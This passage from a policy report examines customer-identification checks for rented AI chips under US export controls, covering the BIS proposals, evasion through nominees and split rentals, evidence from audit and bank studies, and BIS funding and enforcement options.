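- verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners before opening an account, by whatever methods gave the provider a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were;
- require foreign resellers to run similar checks, and drop those that did not;
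- certify their procedures to BIS every year, and report how many foreign customers they had failed to verify;
- report large training runs by foreign customers within 15 days.

BIS decided not to ask for national identity numbers because it thought this would be too burdensome and unnecessary. A provider with a good programme for preventing abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks, but not from reporting training runs.

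The Commerce Secretary could also have ordered providers to restrict or close the accounts of particular foreign users or of users in particular countries. But providers would not have had to act until 180 days after the decision, enough time for a customer to finish a substantial training run.

The training report would have covered the customer's identity, the expected number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the security of the model's weights. BIS left the size threshold for reporting to later rules. Until BIS set one, Biden's order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations on a cluster able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster that fast would need about 101,000 H100s, so the Singapore order would have been far too small to require a report.

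The proposal would have covered different providers from the November 2026 rule. The proposal would have applied to American companies but not their foreign subsidiaries, and to foreign cloud companies only if they resold American services. A Malaysian neocloud with its own chips would have had no duties under it. It would have applied to a data centre in Virginia, which the November rule apparently does not cover.

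The comment period for the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024, and BIS has not issued a final rule. Two AI policy database entries, Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* and AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, list the rule as unfinished. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the mandate for the training reports and the added reseller duties. Trump's own 2021 order apparently remains in force, so BIS could return to the identity checks.

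### Proposals that would spare small customers

The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks on any foreign customer, even one using a free trial. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) had already proposed a narrower approach, with checks only on customers who rented enough computing power to develop the most advanced models. Providers would keep records on these customers and report high-risk ones to the government.

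Egan and Heim saw renting out chips as easier to control than selling them, because a provider can limit a customer's computing power or cut it off at any time. They wanted the US government to design the scheme with industry, build up the staff to run it, and persuade other countries to adopt compatible rules.

They also wanted the threshold to change over time, though it is not obvious whether it should rise or fall. As chips get faster and cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary customers, which is a reason to raise it. But developers also keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with less computing, which is a reason to lower it. The case for raising it is stronger if the aim is to watch the leading developers, and the case for lowering it is stronger if the aim is to keep a particular capability from China.

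*Governing Through the Cloud*, published two months after the BIS proposal, gave providers a larger role. It argued that they should secure the systems they host, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. Record-keeping is the easiest to start with because providers already have most of the information. Verification is harder because a provider would have to compare what a customer says it is doing with what the machines are doing.

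The schemes differ enormously in how many customers they would affect:

| Scheme | Size at which it applies | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal: identity check | Any foreign account | None needed |
| 2024 proposal: training report, under the interim test | 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ a second | 101,000 |
| Egan and Heim | A changing threshold near the most advanced models | Not fixed |
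| November 2026 licence | More than 12,000,000 TPP | 758 |

A threshold saves a lot of work, but a customer can stay under it by splitting a large job among several providers, unless those providers share information.

### The customer check for chips sold to China

One US policy already makes customer checks a condition of selling chips. Under the January 2026 policy on the H200 and similar chips, an exporter that wants case-by-case review must show BIS how the buyer in China will control remote use.

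The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the exporter to submit a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures with the application. The exporter must list every intended remote user located in, or with an ultimate parent in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The exporter must also confirm that no military or military-intelligence user, and no company on the Entity List, will have remote access.

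The policy therefore allows a Chinese cloud company to rent H200s to Chinese customers, but BIS gets a list of their names first. BIS can compare the list with its own intelligence, which a private provider can't do. A cloud company's customers change all the time, however, so the list goes out of date. The published conditions don't set a schedule for the exporter to update it, though BIS could write one into individual licences.

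Buyers that rent out the chips also need BIS's approval to transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, and they may not let barred parties use algorithms trained on the chips, even indirectly. These aims are sensible, but the exporter has to rely on the buyer's word. A customer in China can copy a file of weights in minutes, and neither the exporter nor BIS would see it happen.

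BIS says it will "routinely confirm" relevant parts of what applicants tell it. It can visit a buyer in China only if the commerce ministry arranges the visit, so it may often have to do this remotely. BIS expected the policy to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year. Beijing was reportedly blocking H200 purchases by mid-2026, so the customer check may have been little used so far.

### Cost

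The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the 2024 proposal would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year, with one-off costs spread over ten years. The range is wide because BIS didn't know how many companies resell cloud services. The low estimate is for 25 providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 American telecoms resellers, although BIS thought most of them probably didn't sell cloud services. The average cost per company is about $11,000 a year at the low end and $93,000 at the high end.

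BIS assumed that identifying a customer, verifying its identity and keeping the record would take an employee 20 minutes. That is reasonable for a person with a passport and a credit card, but far too little for the Singapore company and its holding company. Even if lawyers spent $50,000 tracing the owners, that would be only about 0.3% of the $17.3 million order, so cost is a poor argument against checking large orders carefully. For a customer renting 80 chips for a month at the same rate, the same investigation would equal 43% of the bill, which is a good argument for requiring such investigations only above a threshold.

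BIS refused to exempt small cloud providers in 2024 because hackers can do serious damage from a small provider's servers. That reasoning applies less to export controls, because training an advanced model takes a great many chips. But a small provider could still have one very large customer, so a threshold based on order size makes more sense than an exemption for small providers.

### Privacy

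i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for internet infrastructure companies, told the department that it had "grave concerns" about the effects on users who value the privacy of their personal and commercial information. The proposal covered much more than AI chips, including services that speed up websites and translate their names into network addresses. It would have required many companies to collect data on people who had nothing to do with AI, and a store of identity documents and payment details is itself a target for thieves.

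In the proposal, BIS had already responded to comments from 2021 about data protection laws, saying that those laws either did not protect the information or had exemptions that allowed providers to collect it. That answer is weak for European companies, which have to satisfy European regulators. The proposal did require providers to keep the records secure and to limit access to staff who needed them. A check that applied only to large orders for AI chips would avoid most of the problem, because it would mainly concern companies and their owners.

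Commercial secrets are harder to protect. A report of a training run's size and dates reveals a foreign developer's plans to the US government, and that developer's competitors may be American. A group of French AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron in 2024 that the reporting plan threatened trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance" of the industry. Allison and Triolo suggested that developers could report to their own governments instead, which would share selected information with each other. Cloud companies would only confirm that a customer had reported. This could work well among allies, but covering the customers who matter most to export controls would require China's help.

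### Foreign customers and resellers

Some companies warned that the proposed customer checks would drive foreign customers from American cloud providers to competitors based elsewhere. The risk of losing honest customers was real in 2024, because they could avoid the checks by choosing a French or Malaysian provider. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from a Washington think tank that supported the proposal's aim, said that the proposal's flaws would make it ineffective.

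The November 2026 rule greatly reduces that advantage for large orders. Its requirements depend on the chip, so a Malaysian neocloud with Nvidia hardware has to ask the same questions about a Chinese parent as an American cloud company operating abroad. A customer could avoid those questions only by using chips outside US jurisdiction. Some may do so, but they would give up access to Nvidia's best products.

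A provider that rents chips to a reseller may know nothing about the reseller's customers. The 2024 proposal would have made American providers responsible for their foreign resellers' checks. Providers would have had to give BIS a reseller's written procedures within ten days of a request, and end the relationship within 30 days if they knew that the reseller had not fixed its failings.

This would have been a considerable burden for a provider with hundreds of resellers. BIS expected teaching a provider's resellers the rules to take about three weeks of a manager's time and ten hours of a lawyer's. It acknowledged that it could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, because providers keep that information confidential. To ease the burden, it planned to give providers up to a year to comply and to let American resellers adopt their supplier's procedures instead of writing their own.

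Exempting resellers would have meant less work for providers, but any customer could then have avoided the checks by renting through one. A provider can limit the work by writing the duty to identify customers into its contracts with resellers. A contract could let a reseller serve small customers freely but require it to report the name and ultimate parent of anyone who wants hundreds of chips. The provider would also need the right to inspect the reseller's records to verify those reports.

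## Do customer checks catch those who hide their identity?

Customers can hide who they are by choosing which documents to show the provider. They can present a real company, a real passport and a well-funded bank account without revealing the person or firm behind them. Researchers have tested customer checks against this kind of concealment mainly in finance, where the checks performed poorly. Cloud companies have one advantage over banks, which is that large orders for AI chips are few and expensive, so staff can investigate each one.

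### Customers who look legitimate

Suppose a company registered four months ago wants to rent 1,000 H100s. Its registration is genuine, its directors are on no watchlist, and nobody has written about it. A front company would look like this, but so would many real AI start-ups, which may have a large investment, few staff and no customers yet. A provider that refused every new company would turn away a good part of its market.

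The provider can ask a start-up who its investors are and talk to its engineers. A real start-up should be able to meet both requests easily, because its investors and its engineers' former employers can confirm the answers. If the answers are false but plausible, the provider probably breaks no law by accepting the customer.

A nominee owner, who holds shares on paper for someone else, is harder to detect. People sometimes use nominees for innocent reasons such as privacy. The nominee's passport is real, so the identity check succeeds, but the provider still doesn't know who controls the company. In *Behavioral Institutionalism*, a conference draft about banks, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2021) distinguish confirming who a person is from confirming that this person really owns the company.

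Avellar considers enhanced customer checks an effective way to detect concealed ownership. In these checks, exporters search company filings and other public information for hidden links. They might find that a director also sits on the board of a company on the Entity List, but they can't find a private agreement between a nominee and the real owner if nobody filed it. Avellar adds that these checks screen buyers before a sale but don't monitor them afterwards. This is a serious gap for a six-month rental, since the customer's shares could change hands in the second month.

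When a user buys computing through a reseller, the cloud provider may check a real business and never learn who the user is. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the American think tank Institute for Security and Technology, mentions reports that users linked to China had reached cloud providers this way, through intermediaries in places with permissive rules. Even a reseller contractually required to check its customers may have fewer staff to do so than the provider, and a stronger interest in making the sale.

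A customer that one provider turns away can also try another. Suppose each provider has an 80% chance of detecting a disguised customer. If the providers' checks were independent, a disguised customer that approached three of them would have a 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, chance of being accepted by at least one. The real figure is probably lower, because providers consult many of the same registers and databases, so a disguise that fails with one provider is likely to fail with others.

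### Buying from several providers

Some customers can escape notice without hiding their identity, by splitting their rentals among several providers. Suppose a Chinese-owned company rents 600 H100s from each of five unconnected providers. Each rental comes to about 9.5 million TPP, which is under the licence threshold of 12 million. No provider sees the total of 47.5 million, which is nearly four times the threshold.

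The rule adds up computing power only within one data centre or across linked ones, so each of the five rentals may be lawful even if BIS knows about all of them.

Some members of the working group that Tang and Tran consulted saw the same weakness in thresholds generally. They said that if a customer could split a sensitive job across about ten clusters, the monitoring threshold might have to be a tenth of the job size that worries the government. A tenth of the current licence threshold is 1.2 million TPP, or about 76 H100s, which would fill ten ordinary servers. Plenty of start-ups and university groups could need that many. Other members thought that a well-chosen threshold would still affect few people, since typical research and commercial work uses orders of magnitude less computing than training a leading model.

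Pooled reporting would deal with part of the problem. Providers would report their larger customers to BIS or a shared clearing house, which would add up each customer's rentals. Whichever body received the reports could also spot customers who named different owners to different providers, or who described the same project as a recommender system to one and a chatbot to another. If providers also reported refusals, a rejected customer could not simply start again elsewhere.

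The totals are accurate only if the clearing house can tell which rentals belong to the same customer. If the five rentals went to five companies with five nominee owners, it would see five modest customers. It would need more revealing data to connect them. Tang and Tran list possible clues, including the timing of access, payment details and the way customers coordinate their jobs. They warn that collecting such data would mainly affect lawful users, including academics and start-ups, and that providers would need clear limits on what they keep and who may see it.

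If providers shared refusals, one provider's mistake could shut an honest company out of the whole market, so the company would need a quick way to appeal. BIS would also have to change the rule to count computing power by customer before it could act on a total found through the pool.

### Why scattered chips are worth less for training

Splitting an order harms a large training run more than it harms a service that runs a finished model, because the chips in a training run exchange results after every batch of data. That exchange takes much longer between distant sites than inside one data centre.

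A hypothetical example gives a sense of the difference. A customer has 757 H100s at each of ten sites and wants to train a model with 70 billion parameters, or weights. At two bytes each, the parameters take up 140 gigabytes. If a batch contains four million tokens, or word fragments, and each token requires six operations per parameter, the arithmetic for one batch is:

6 × 70 billion × 4 million ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations

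The ten sites together would finish this in about 0.6 seconds at 40% of their rated speed. A site with a connection of 10 gigabits per second would then need 112 seconds to send its results and another 112 seconds to receive the combined results. The chips would be idle more than 99% of the time.

Developers can reduce the waiting by letting each site process many batches before it shares its results. With 500 batches between exchanges, the sites in the example would compute for about 280 seconds and wait for 224, so the chips would be busy a little over half the time. A faster connection would reduce the waiting further. However, the model may learn less from each batch when sites share less often, and a fault or closed account at any one provider would disrupt the run. Spreading the chips across providers therefore makes training harder, but not impossible.

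Running a model involves no such exchange between sites. The 70-billion-parameter model fits on one eight-chip server, which can answer users without contacting any other. A company with 600 chips at each of five providers could serve about as many people as one with 3,000 chips in a single building. The answer-generating part of reinforcement learning can be split across sites in the same way. A threshold for each data centre therefore hinders training a large model from scratch more than it hinders running one for millions of users.

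### What happened when researchers posed as customers

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) describes two large tests of whether the firms that set up companies follow customer-identification rules. The researchers invented 21 consultants of various nationalities, who each wanted to set up a company to limit liability, reduce tax and keep matters confidential. In 2010 and 2011 the researchers sent 7,146 email enquiries to almost 3,800 such firms and asked for the price and which identity documents the firm required.

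About 60% of the enquiries got no answer. Of the replies, 22% offered to form a company without any identification, which makes its real owner very hard to trace. On average, a customer had to approach about 11 firms to get such an offer, compared with more than 25 in offshore centres and around 10 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that had promoted the rules. American firms rarely answered, but 274 of their 660 replies offered an untraceable company. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also found that firms in OECD countries complied less than those in developing countries.

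The researchers repeated the test in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 enquiries. Governments had passed many ownership laws in the meantime, but the average number of approaches had slipped from 11 to 10. The two groups of firms were not the same, so the small decline means little. The lack of any visible improvement is more telling. One possible reason is that the new public ownership registers did not verify what people entered. The British register included an owner named Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven". (Britain has since begun to require identity checks for its register.)

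A companion experiment used real companies to test banks, which face much closer supervision. *Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports that banks drew little or no distinction between high-risk and low-risk companies when answering them, offering accounts or identifying their owners. According to the 2021 draft by Findley and colleagues, the team sent 15,563 enquiries to about 5,000 banks and received answers to 22.7%. It registered companies in places ranging from New Zealand, a low-risk baseline, to countries with a reputation for corruption, and tried to register one in Pakistan to suggest a risk of terrorist financing.

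Banks did refuse more often when the email stressed that the owner would not disclose his identity, or when the customer came from Pakistan. But they mostly accepted or rejected customers, and did not ask risky ones for more proof. According to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021), about a third of the replies that requested identification did not specify that it had to be the owner's, so an employee's passport would apparently have been enough.

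These tests measured answers to a first email, and a bank might have asked for more before it opened an account. Some banks that never replied may have been avoiding a risk, although about 75% of banks had also ignored a harmless enquiry that the team sent beforehand. However, the tests were too easy to pass, because a firm only had to ask for proof of the owner's identity. A nominee with a genuine passport could have satisfied many of the firms that passed.

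### How much dirty money do the checks stop?

Nobody knows how much crime customer checks prevent. The usual substitute is the share of criminal money that governments seize, and it is tiny:

| Estimate | Share of criminal money |
|---|---|
| United Nations, worldwide, published in 2011 | Under 1% seized and frozen |
| Europol, the EU's police agency, for 2010–14 | 2.2% seized or frozen, 1.1% confiscated |
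| Europol, published in 2023 | 2.2% to 4.4% seized |

The worldwide figure comes from the UN Information Service's *UNODC Estimates that Criminals may have Laundered US$ 1.6 Trillion in 2009* (2011), and the European figures come from the Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen* and Agence Europe's *EU law enforcement agencies still only succeed in recovering a tiny proportion*. The journal article *Uncomfortable truths?* uses such seizure rates to conclude that the present system is almost completely ineffective at disrupting serious crime.

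The numbers are too weak to support that conclusion. Estimates of total criminal income are unreliable, as Europol's *Criminal asset recovery in the EU* acknowledges. More importantly, a seizure happens after a criminal has made the money. If a bank turns a criminal away, or the prospect of questions deters one from applying, no seizure follows, so seizure figures miss this effect of the checks.

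In *Money Laundering*, Levi and Reuter (2006) found weak evidence that anti-money-laundering rules had no major effect on crime, but they also found that the rules help investigators. Cloud checks could help in the same way. A customer that lies about its owner leaves a signed false statement and a payment trail, which investigators can use long after the provider has accepted the order.

### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

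Banks and neoclouds both have to identify the person behind a company while relying heavily on documents the customer supplies, and both make money by accepting the customer. But a neocloud may have only a few customers who want a thousand chips, while a bank may have a great many business customers who each bring in little.

The effect on false alarms is large. Suppose a cloud company has 10,000 customers, 20 of whom conceal who they are. Its screening catches 80% of the concealed customers and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. (All these numbers are hypothetical.) The result is:

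true alarms = 0.80 × 20 = 16

false alarms = 0.02 × 9,980 ≈ 200

Only about one alarm in 14 is real. If staff spend ten hours on each alarm, they need roughly 2,160 hours, a little more than one employee's working year, which a large company can afford. The greater danger is that staff who clear a dozen innocent customers in a row start to expect the next one to be innocent too.

Now suppose that 15 of the 20 concealed customers are among the 200 largest accounts, and the company screens only those:

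| Customers screened | True alarms | False alarms | Concealed customers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 16 | about 200 | 4 |
| The 200 largest | 12 | about 4 | 8 |

The company finds four fewer concealed customers but avoids nearly all the false alarms. Three-quarters of its alarms are now real, so staff can spend weeks on each. Five of the eight customers it misses have small accounts, which are less useful for training a large model.

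The 80% catch rate is the most doubtful number in the example, because customers who know what a screen looks for will prepare for it. If the rate fell to 20%, the company would find only four of the 20 concealed customers after screening all 10,000 customers, and it would still have to clear about 200 false alarms.

Providers have other advantages over banks. A training run occupies the provider's machines for weeks or months, and the provider can stop it at any time, whereas a bank transfer is over in moments. A developer who splits a training run across sites also loses time whenever the sites exchange data, while a criminal can spread money over many small accounts and lose little.

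However, a valuable order does not guarantee a careful check. In the bank experiment, Findley and colleagues varied the value of the company's stated business from $500,000 to $30 million, which made no significant difference to how banks responded. The researchers suspect that staff follow fixed routines whatever the customer looks like. A cloud company that wants large orders checked more closely would have to write that into its procedure and assign named staff and time to it.

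Neoclouds may also have weaker incentives than banks to turn away suspicious customers. A single order for 2,000 chips could be a big part of a small neocloud's income, while a large bank loses little by rejecting one doubtful client. Banks that take on criminals risk fines in the billions of dollars, and supervisors inspect their procedures. Neoclouds have no equivalent supervisor, though they do risk losing their supply of chips.

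### Few real tests so far

It is hard to find well-documented cases from 2025 or 2026 in which a cloud provider's own checks caught or missed a disguised customer. Providers have little reason to publicise a refusal, and a disguise that works stays secret. The rentals that journalists reported in 2025 are poor tests of these checks, because Chinese customers had less reason to hide their identity before the November 2026 rule.

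The closest examples come from companies that sell hardware or run data centers. Checks worked when Nvidia and Supermicro reported the Thai order for 750 servers. But Nvidia accepted Megaspeed as a partner within four days, and DayOne dropped Megaspeed's Malaysian affiliate only after BIS had put Megaspeed on the Entity List. By then the government had done the investigating, and any company could find Megaspeed's name on a public list.

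Chinese customers above the licence threshold now have a much stronger reason to hide their identity. If one of them stops renting 1,000 chips shortly before the February 2027 deadline for existing rentals, and a new Singaporean company rents all of them the same week, the provider should find out whether the two are connected.

### Which customers the checks stop

A competent check should stop a company that orders in its own name, a subsidiary whose parent appears in public filings, and a small firm that can't explain where its money comes from. These categories probably include many of the Chinese companies that want to rent chips abroad. A large listed company has auditors and lawyers, and it could lose access to other American technology if someone exposes a false declaration.

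Checks are much less likely to stop a buyer with a convincing nominee, plenty of money and engineers outside China, but they do make evasion harder. The buyer has to trust the nominee with a contract worth millions, keep everyone involved quiet for months and accept that the provider could cut off its access halfway through a training run. Avellar argues that a verification method can be worthwhile even if some people evade it, as long as it makes evasion more expensive.

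Customer checks are least effective against a Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of several unlinked providers, which it can do under its real name.

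## Who should do the checking, and who pays?

BIS is the obvious body to collect providers' reports and inspect chips abroad, but it has few inspectors. Chip sellers, outside auditors and the governments of countries such as Malaysia could each take on some of the work, though all of them have reasons to check less thoroughly than they could.

### What BIS can afford

BIS had a budget of $191 million in fiscal year 2025, less than the price of two fighter jets. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found in 2024 that the budget for its core work had hardly grown since 2010 after inflation. Licence applications had meanwhile doubled, from about 20,000 in 2012 to over 40,000 in 2023. (They have since fallen to around 30,500.)

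The Trump administration requested $303 million for BIS for 2026. Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025) reported that a House bill would provide the full amount, a 59% increase. Senate appropriators offered only $211 million, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version* (2025). The final law added $44 million, according to a summary by the House Appropriations Committee. That 23% increase includes several million dollars specifically for semiconductor enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

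The administration requested $450 million for 2027. ARI (2026), an AI policy advocacy group, urged Congress to provide that amount. The House Appropriations Committee's bill would do so, according to the committee's Democrats, and the committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 in May. The Senate's bill would provide slightly less, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

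| Fiscal year | Request | House committee | Senate committee | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | | | $191 million |
| 2026 | $303 million | $303 million | $211 million | $235 million |
| 2027 | $450 million | $450 million | $414.2 million | Apparently not settled |

The 2027 fiscal year began on 1 October 2026, but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft in mid-November, so BIS has presumably been running on temporary funding since the start of October. Either committee's figure would raise the bureau's budget by at least three-quarters in a single year.

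More money should help with some of the problems the Senate staff found. BIS officials told the staff they would make many more end-use checks if they could hire more officers to work abroad, of whom there were only eleven in 2024. The two-agent teams that visit other countries had no budget of their own, so BIS had to fund them from elsewhere. Congress had provided extra funds for checks related to Russia, but BIS could not spend those on China. A former official told a House committee that BIS had employed one person proficient in Mandarin.

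BIS was also limited by its computers, whose core systems date from 2006. The system for licence applications could search for only one company at a time, and some searches failed because of a misplaced full stop or the difference between "Inc." and "Incorporated". The investigations system could not search the text inside documents or accept Excel files, so officers had to convert files and open them one by one. In 2022 BIS staff estimated that they spent 80% of their time looking for data and 20% analysing it. BIS put the cost of modernising at $100 million, less than half of the budget increase it requested for 2027.

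Avellar argues that even $450 million would not fully close the gap. This is probably right if BIS is supposed to inspect every kind of controlled product everywhere. Inspecting AI chips is a much smaller job, because there are fewer buyers and each shipment is worth more.

More money would not fix everything. BIS can legally require chip companies to adopt specific compliance measures, but it preferred voluntary cooperation. From October 2021 to May 2024 it reviewed the compliance programmes of only four semiconductor-related companies. The Senate staff also criticised it for rarely accusing companies of "knowing" violations, which carry heavier penalties. If BIS grew but kept the same habits, it could make more visits and still do little about what it found, just as it did little in many of the cases the inspector general audited.

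BIS also belongs to the Commerce Department, which has other interests. The Associated Press reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has close ties with Nvidia, and that Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November at President Trump's behest, so Huang was running the company again when he testified in December (Mascaro and Jalonick, 2026, *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings*). At that hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let him put profits ahead of national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

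This is a good reason to choose some inspections at random, because officials would then find it harder to spare a company with powerful friends. But none of this proves that anyone at Commerce protected Nvidia or its customers.

### What sellers know, and what they stand to lose

Nvidia and the server makers have information that BIS does not, including the serial numbers of the chips they sold, the names of their direct customers and the delivery addresses. They also hear from customers after a sale. If a Malaysian company bought a server and an engineer in Shenzhen later asks for a replacement part, the manufacturer has a lead that no American export record would contain.

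Manufacturers know less about buyers further down the chain. A manufacturer may know its distributor well, the distributor's customer slightly, and the next buyer not at all. Information held elsewhere in the chain may also fail to reach the manufacturer. Nvidia, for example, undercounted the chips sold to Megaspeed through server makers by 50,000.

A seller may accept a buyer's doubtful explanation because it wants the sale, or refuse because it wants to keep its licences and its reputation. Which motive is stronger depends on the size of the profit and the chance of punishment. Suppose a distributor would make $5 million on a $50 million order that it suspects is meant for China. The maximum civil penalty would be $100 million, so a 5% chance of having to pay it would cancel the expected profit. A chip designer with higher margins might make $25 million on the same order, so the chance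 would have to be 25%.

Few sellers are likely to face odds like that, because BIS closes cases so slowly. Fines have grown, however. Morrison Foerster describes a July 2025 settlement in which an American maker of chip design software agreed to a $95 million administrative penalty and $45 million in forfeitures over exports to a Chinese company on the Entity List. Still, losing its export licences would threaten a company as rich as Nvidia much more than a fine would.

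Liability rules also give sellers some reason to avoid learning much about their buyers, because a seller that ships to a permitted buyer is usually liable for a later diversion only if it had knowledge of it.

The Megaspeed investigation may test this. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), an article in Fortune, reported that Nvidia says in its defence that it did not know, and that a Republican senator has demanded the letters that would show what Commerce had told the company. If the letters contain specific warnings, Nvidia will find it harder to argue that it had no reason to suspect later sales.

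The Senate staff wanted BIS to bring "knowing" charges when a company fails to investigate clear warning signs. Congress could go further and make sellers pay for any diversion, whatever they knew. Sellers would then check their customers much more carefully, but they would probably also stop selling to small or new companies, because a careful check costs almost as much for 80 chips as for 8,000. A better compromise, which some registry proposals recommend, is to make the last registered holder of a missing chip responsible, since that company had control of it most recently.

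Stricter penalties work best if companies know what BIS expects. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, observes that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. A large manufacturer can hire lawyers instead, but a reseller with ten employees may not recognise a warning sign.

In response to the scandal, Nvidia announced in November that a new chief compliance officer would report to both the chief executive and the board. Direct access to the board is important because Congress is investigating the chief executive's relationship with Megaspeed's founder. Nvidia's site visits remain useful, but BIS should treat the results as evidence from an interested party and recheck some of them.

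Banks could help too, since they can see where the money comes from. According to Morrison Foerster, one defendant who has pleaded guilty in the Texas smuggling case received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China. In a California case, prosecutors allege that ALX Solutions shipped chips through Singapore and Malaysia and took about $1 million from a Chinese company that its shipping documents did not name. ALX also failed a BIS end-use check in Singapore.

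ALX's founders set up the company 20 days after BIS began to require licences for the chips. A bank could have noticed this timing when large payments started to arrive. But a bank cannot see where the chips go, so its suspicions are useful mainly for deciding whom to inspect.

### Auditors accredited by BIS

Outside auditors could make many of the visits that BIS lacks the staff to make. Avellar describes a system in which BIS would accredit independent firms to verify where chips are and who uses them. He refers to a fuller proposal by Aarne and Grunewald of IAPS, *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. No such system exists yet, but BIS could start one by making an audit a condition of an export licence. The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries would let BIS reach many of the riskiest buyers this way.

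The term "market-powered" suggests that companies would pay for the audits, so the number of auditors could grow with the trade instead of with BIS's budget. Audits would be cheap for large buyers. If a visit cost $20,000, it would add about 0.01% to the cost of 5,000 chips at $35,000 each, but 0.7% for a company with 80 chips.

An auditor who depends on a client for next year's fee may try to please it, like the "friendly" auditor in the Supermicro allegations. Accreditation alone would not prevent this, because the client could choose the most lenient firm on the approved list.

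Pollution auditing provides good evidence that better rules for auditors can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and auditors often reported illegal emissions as legal. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues assigned auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met the legal limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

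BIS could copy all three rules by choosing the auditor and the chips to inspect, collecting the fees itself, and sending its own officers back to some of the sites. If an auditor signs ten false reports in a year and BIS rechecks 5% of all sites, it has a 40% chance of revisiting at least one of the ten. If it rechecks 20%, the chance rises to 89%. BIS would have to make the second visit quickly, or the auditor could say that the chips had left after the first.

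Auditors could not replace officials entirely. They can't search a locked warehouse, seize a server or compel a witness to talk. A smuggler can also offer an auditor a bribe far larger than the fee for a visit.

### What Singapore and Malaysia can do

The host government's customs officers can open a crate before it leaves, and its police can search a building without the owner's consent. The government may also have access to company registers, tax files and electricity records. A data centre with 5,000 H100s in use draws roughly 7 megawatts, so one that has sold most of its servers should use far less electricity.

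Singapore and Malaysia have both acted. In the $390 million server case, Singapore's prosecutors based their fraud charges on alleged lies to the suppliers about who would use the equipment. Singapore can therefore prosecute a smuggler under its own law without enforcing an American one.

Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. Smugglers are unlikely to apply, but customs officers now have grounds under Malaysian law to stop an undeclared shipment. The requirement doesn't apply when a Chinese company rents chips that stay in Malaysia.

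Both governments have reasons for caution. Singapore says it is not obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, although it expects companies to be honest with their suppliers. China is a major trading partner of both countries, and data centres bring investment and construction work. The November rule's exemption for American-owned companies has probably made cooperation harder to defend at home.

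Besides threatening governments that tolerate evasion, Washington could offer them incentives, such as faster licences for buyers that local authorities have inspected. At present Malaysia would pay for the inspectors and might lose some Chinese business, while the United States would get most of the security benefit. If the offer brought Malaysian companies more chips, their government would have its own reason to look for smugglers.

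### Paying informants

A smuggling scheme needs people who pack boxes, forge leases and drive trucks. Any of them could tell BIS about a shipment before it leaves, while almost no inspection can detect one that early. In July 2025 the Senate Appropriations Committee backed a proposal that would urge, but not require, BIS to pay rewards for reports of illegal chip exports to "foreign adversaries", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025).

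The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would create a reward programme at BIS. The programme would pay informants between 10% and 30% of the fines that resulted from their information. The bill had apparently not become law by early December 2026.

At those rates, a $95 million penalty would earn an informant between $9.5 million and $28.5 million, enough to tempt even a well-paid manager. But the reward depends on BIS collecting the fine. A shell company in Bangkok may have no money left by the time investigators arrive, and the warehouse worker who reported it would then get nothing. To avoid this, BIS could pay a fixed sum from a central fund for each chip it recovers or stops at the border.

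Rewards also attract false and trivial reports, so BIS would need staff who could sort through the reports, some of which would be in Chinese, Malay or Thai. Informants in China could face prison, so BIS would have to protect their identities well. Even so, rewards are probably among the cheapest measures, since BIS would pay large sums only when a tip succeeds.

### How to divide the work

It would be sensible for BIS to choose the inspections and make the final judgement. Sellers would supply the records from which BIS draws the sample. Accredited auditors would make most of the routine visits, and BIS officers would recheck some of these and handle the suspicious cases. Local police and customs would step in when an owner refused entry or could not produce its chips.

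This arrangement makes it harder for one compromised party to hide a diversion. If a seller omitted a sale from its records, the auditor could still find the extra chips on site. An auditor who signed a false report would not know whether BIS planned to return. If the seller, buyer and auditor all colluded, BIS would need an informant or its own intelligence to find out.

### What a sampling programme would cost

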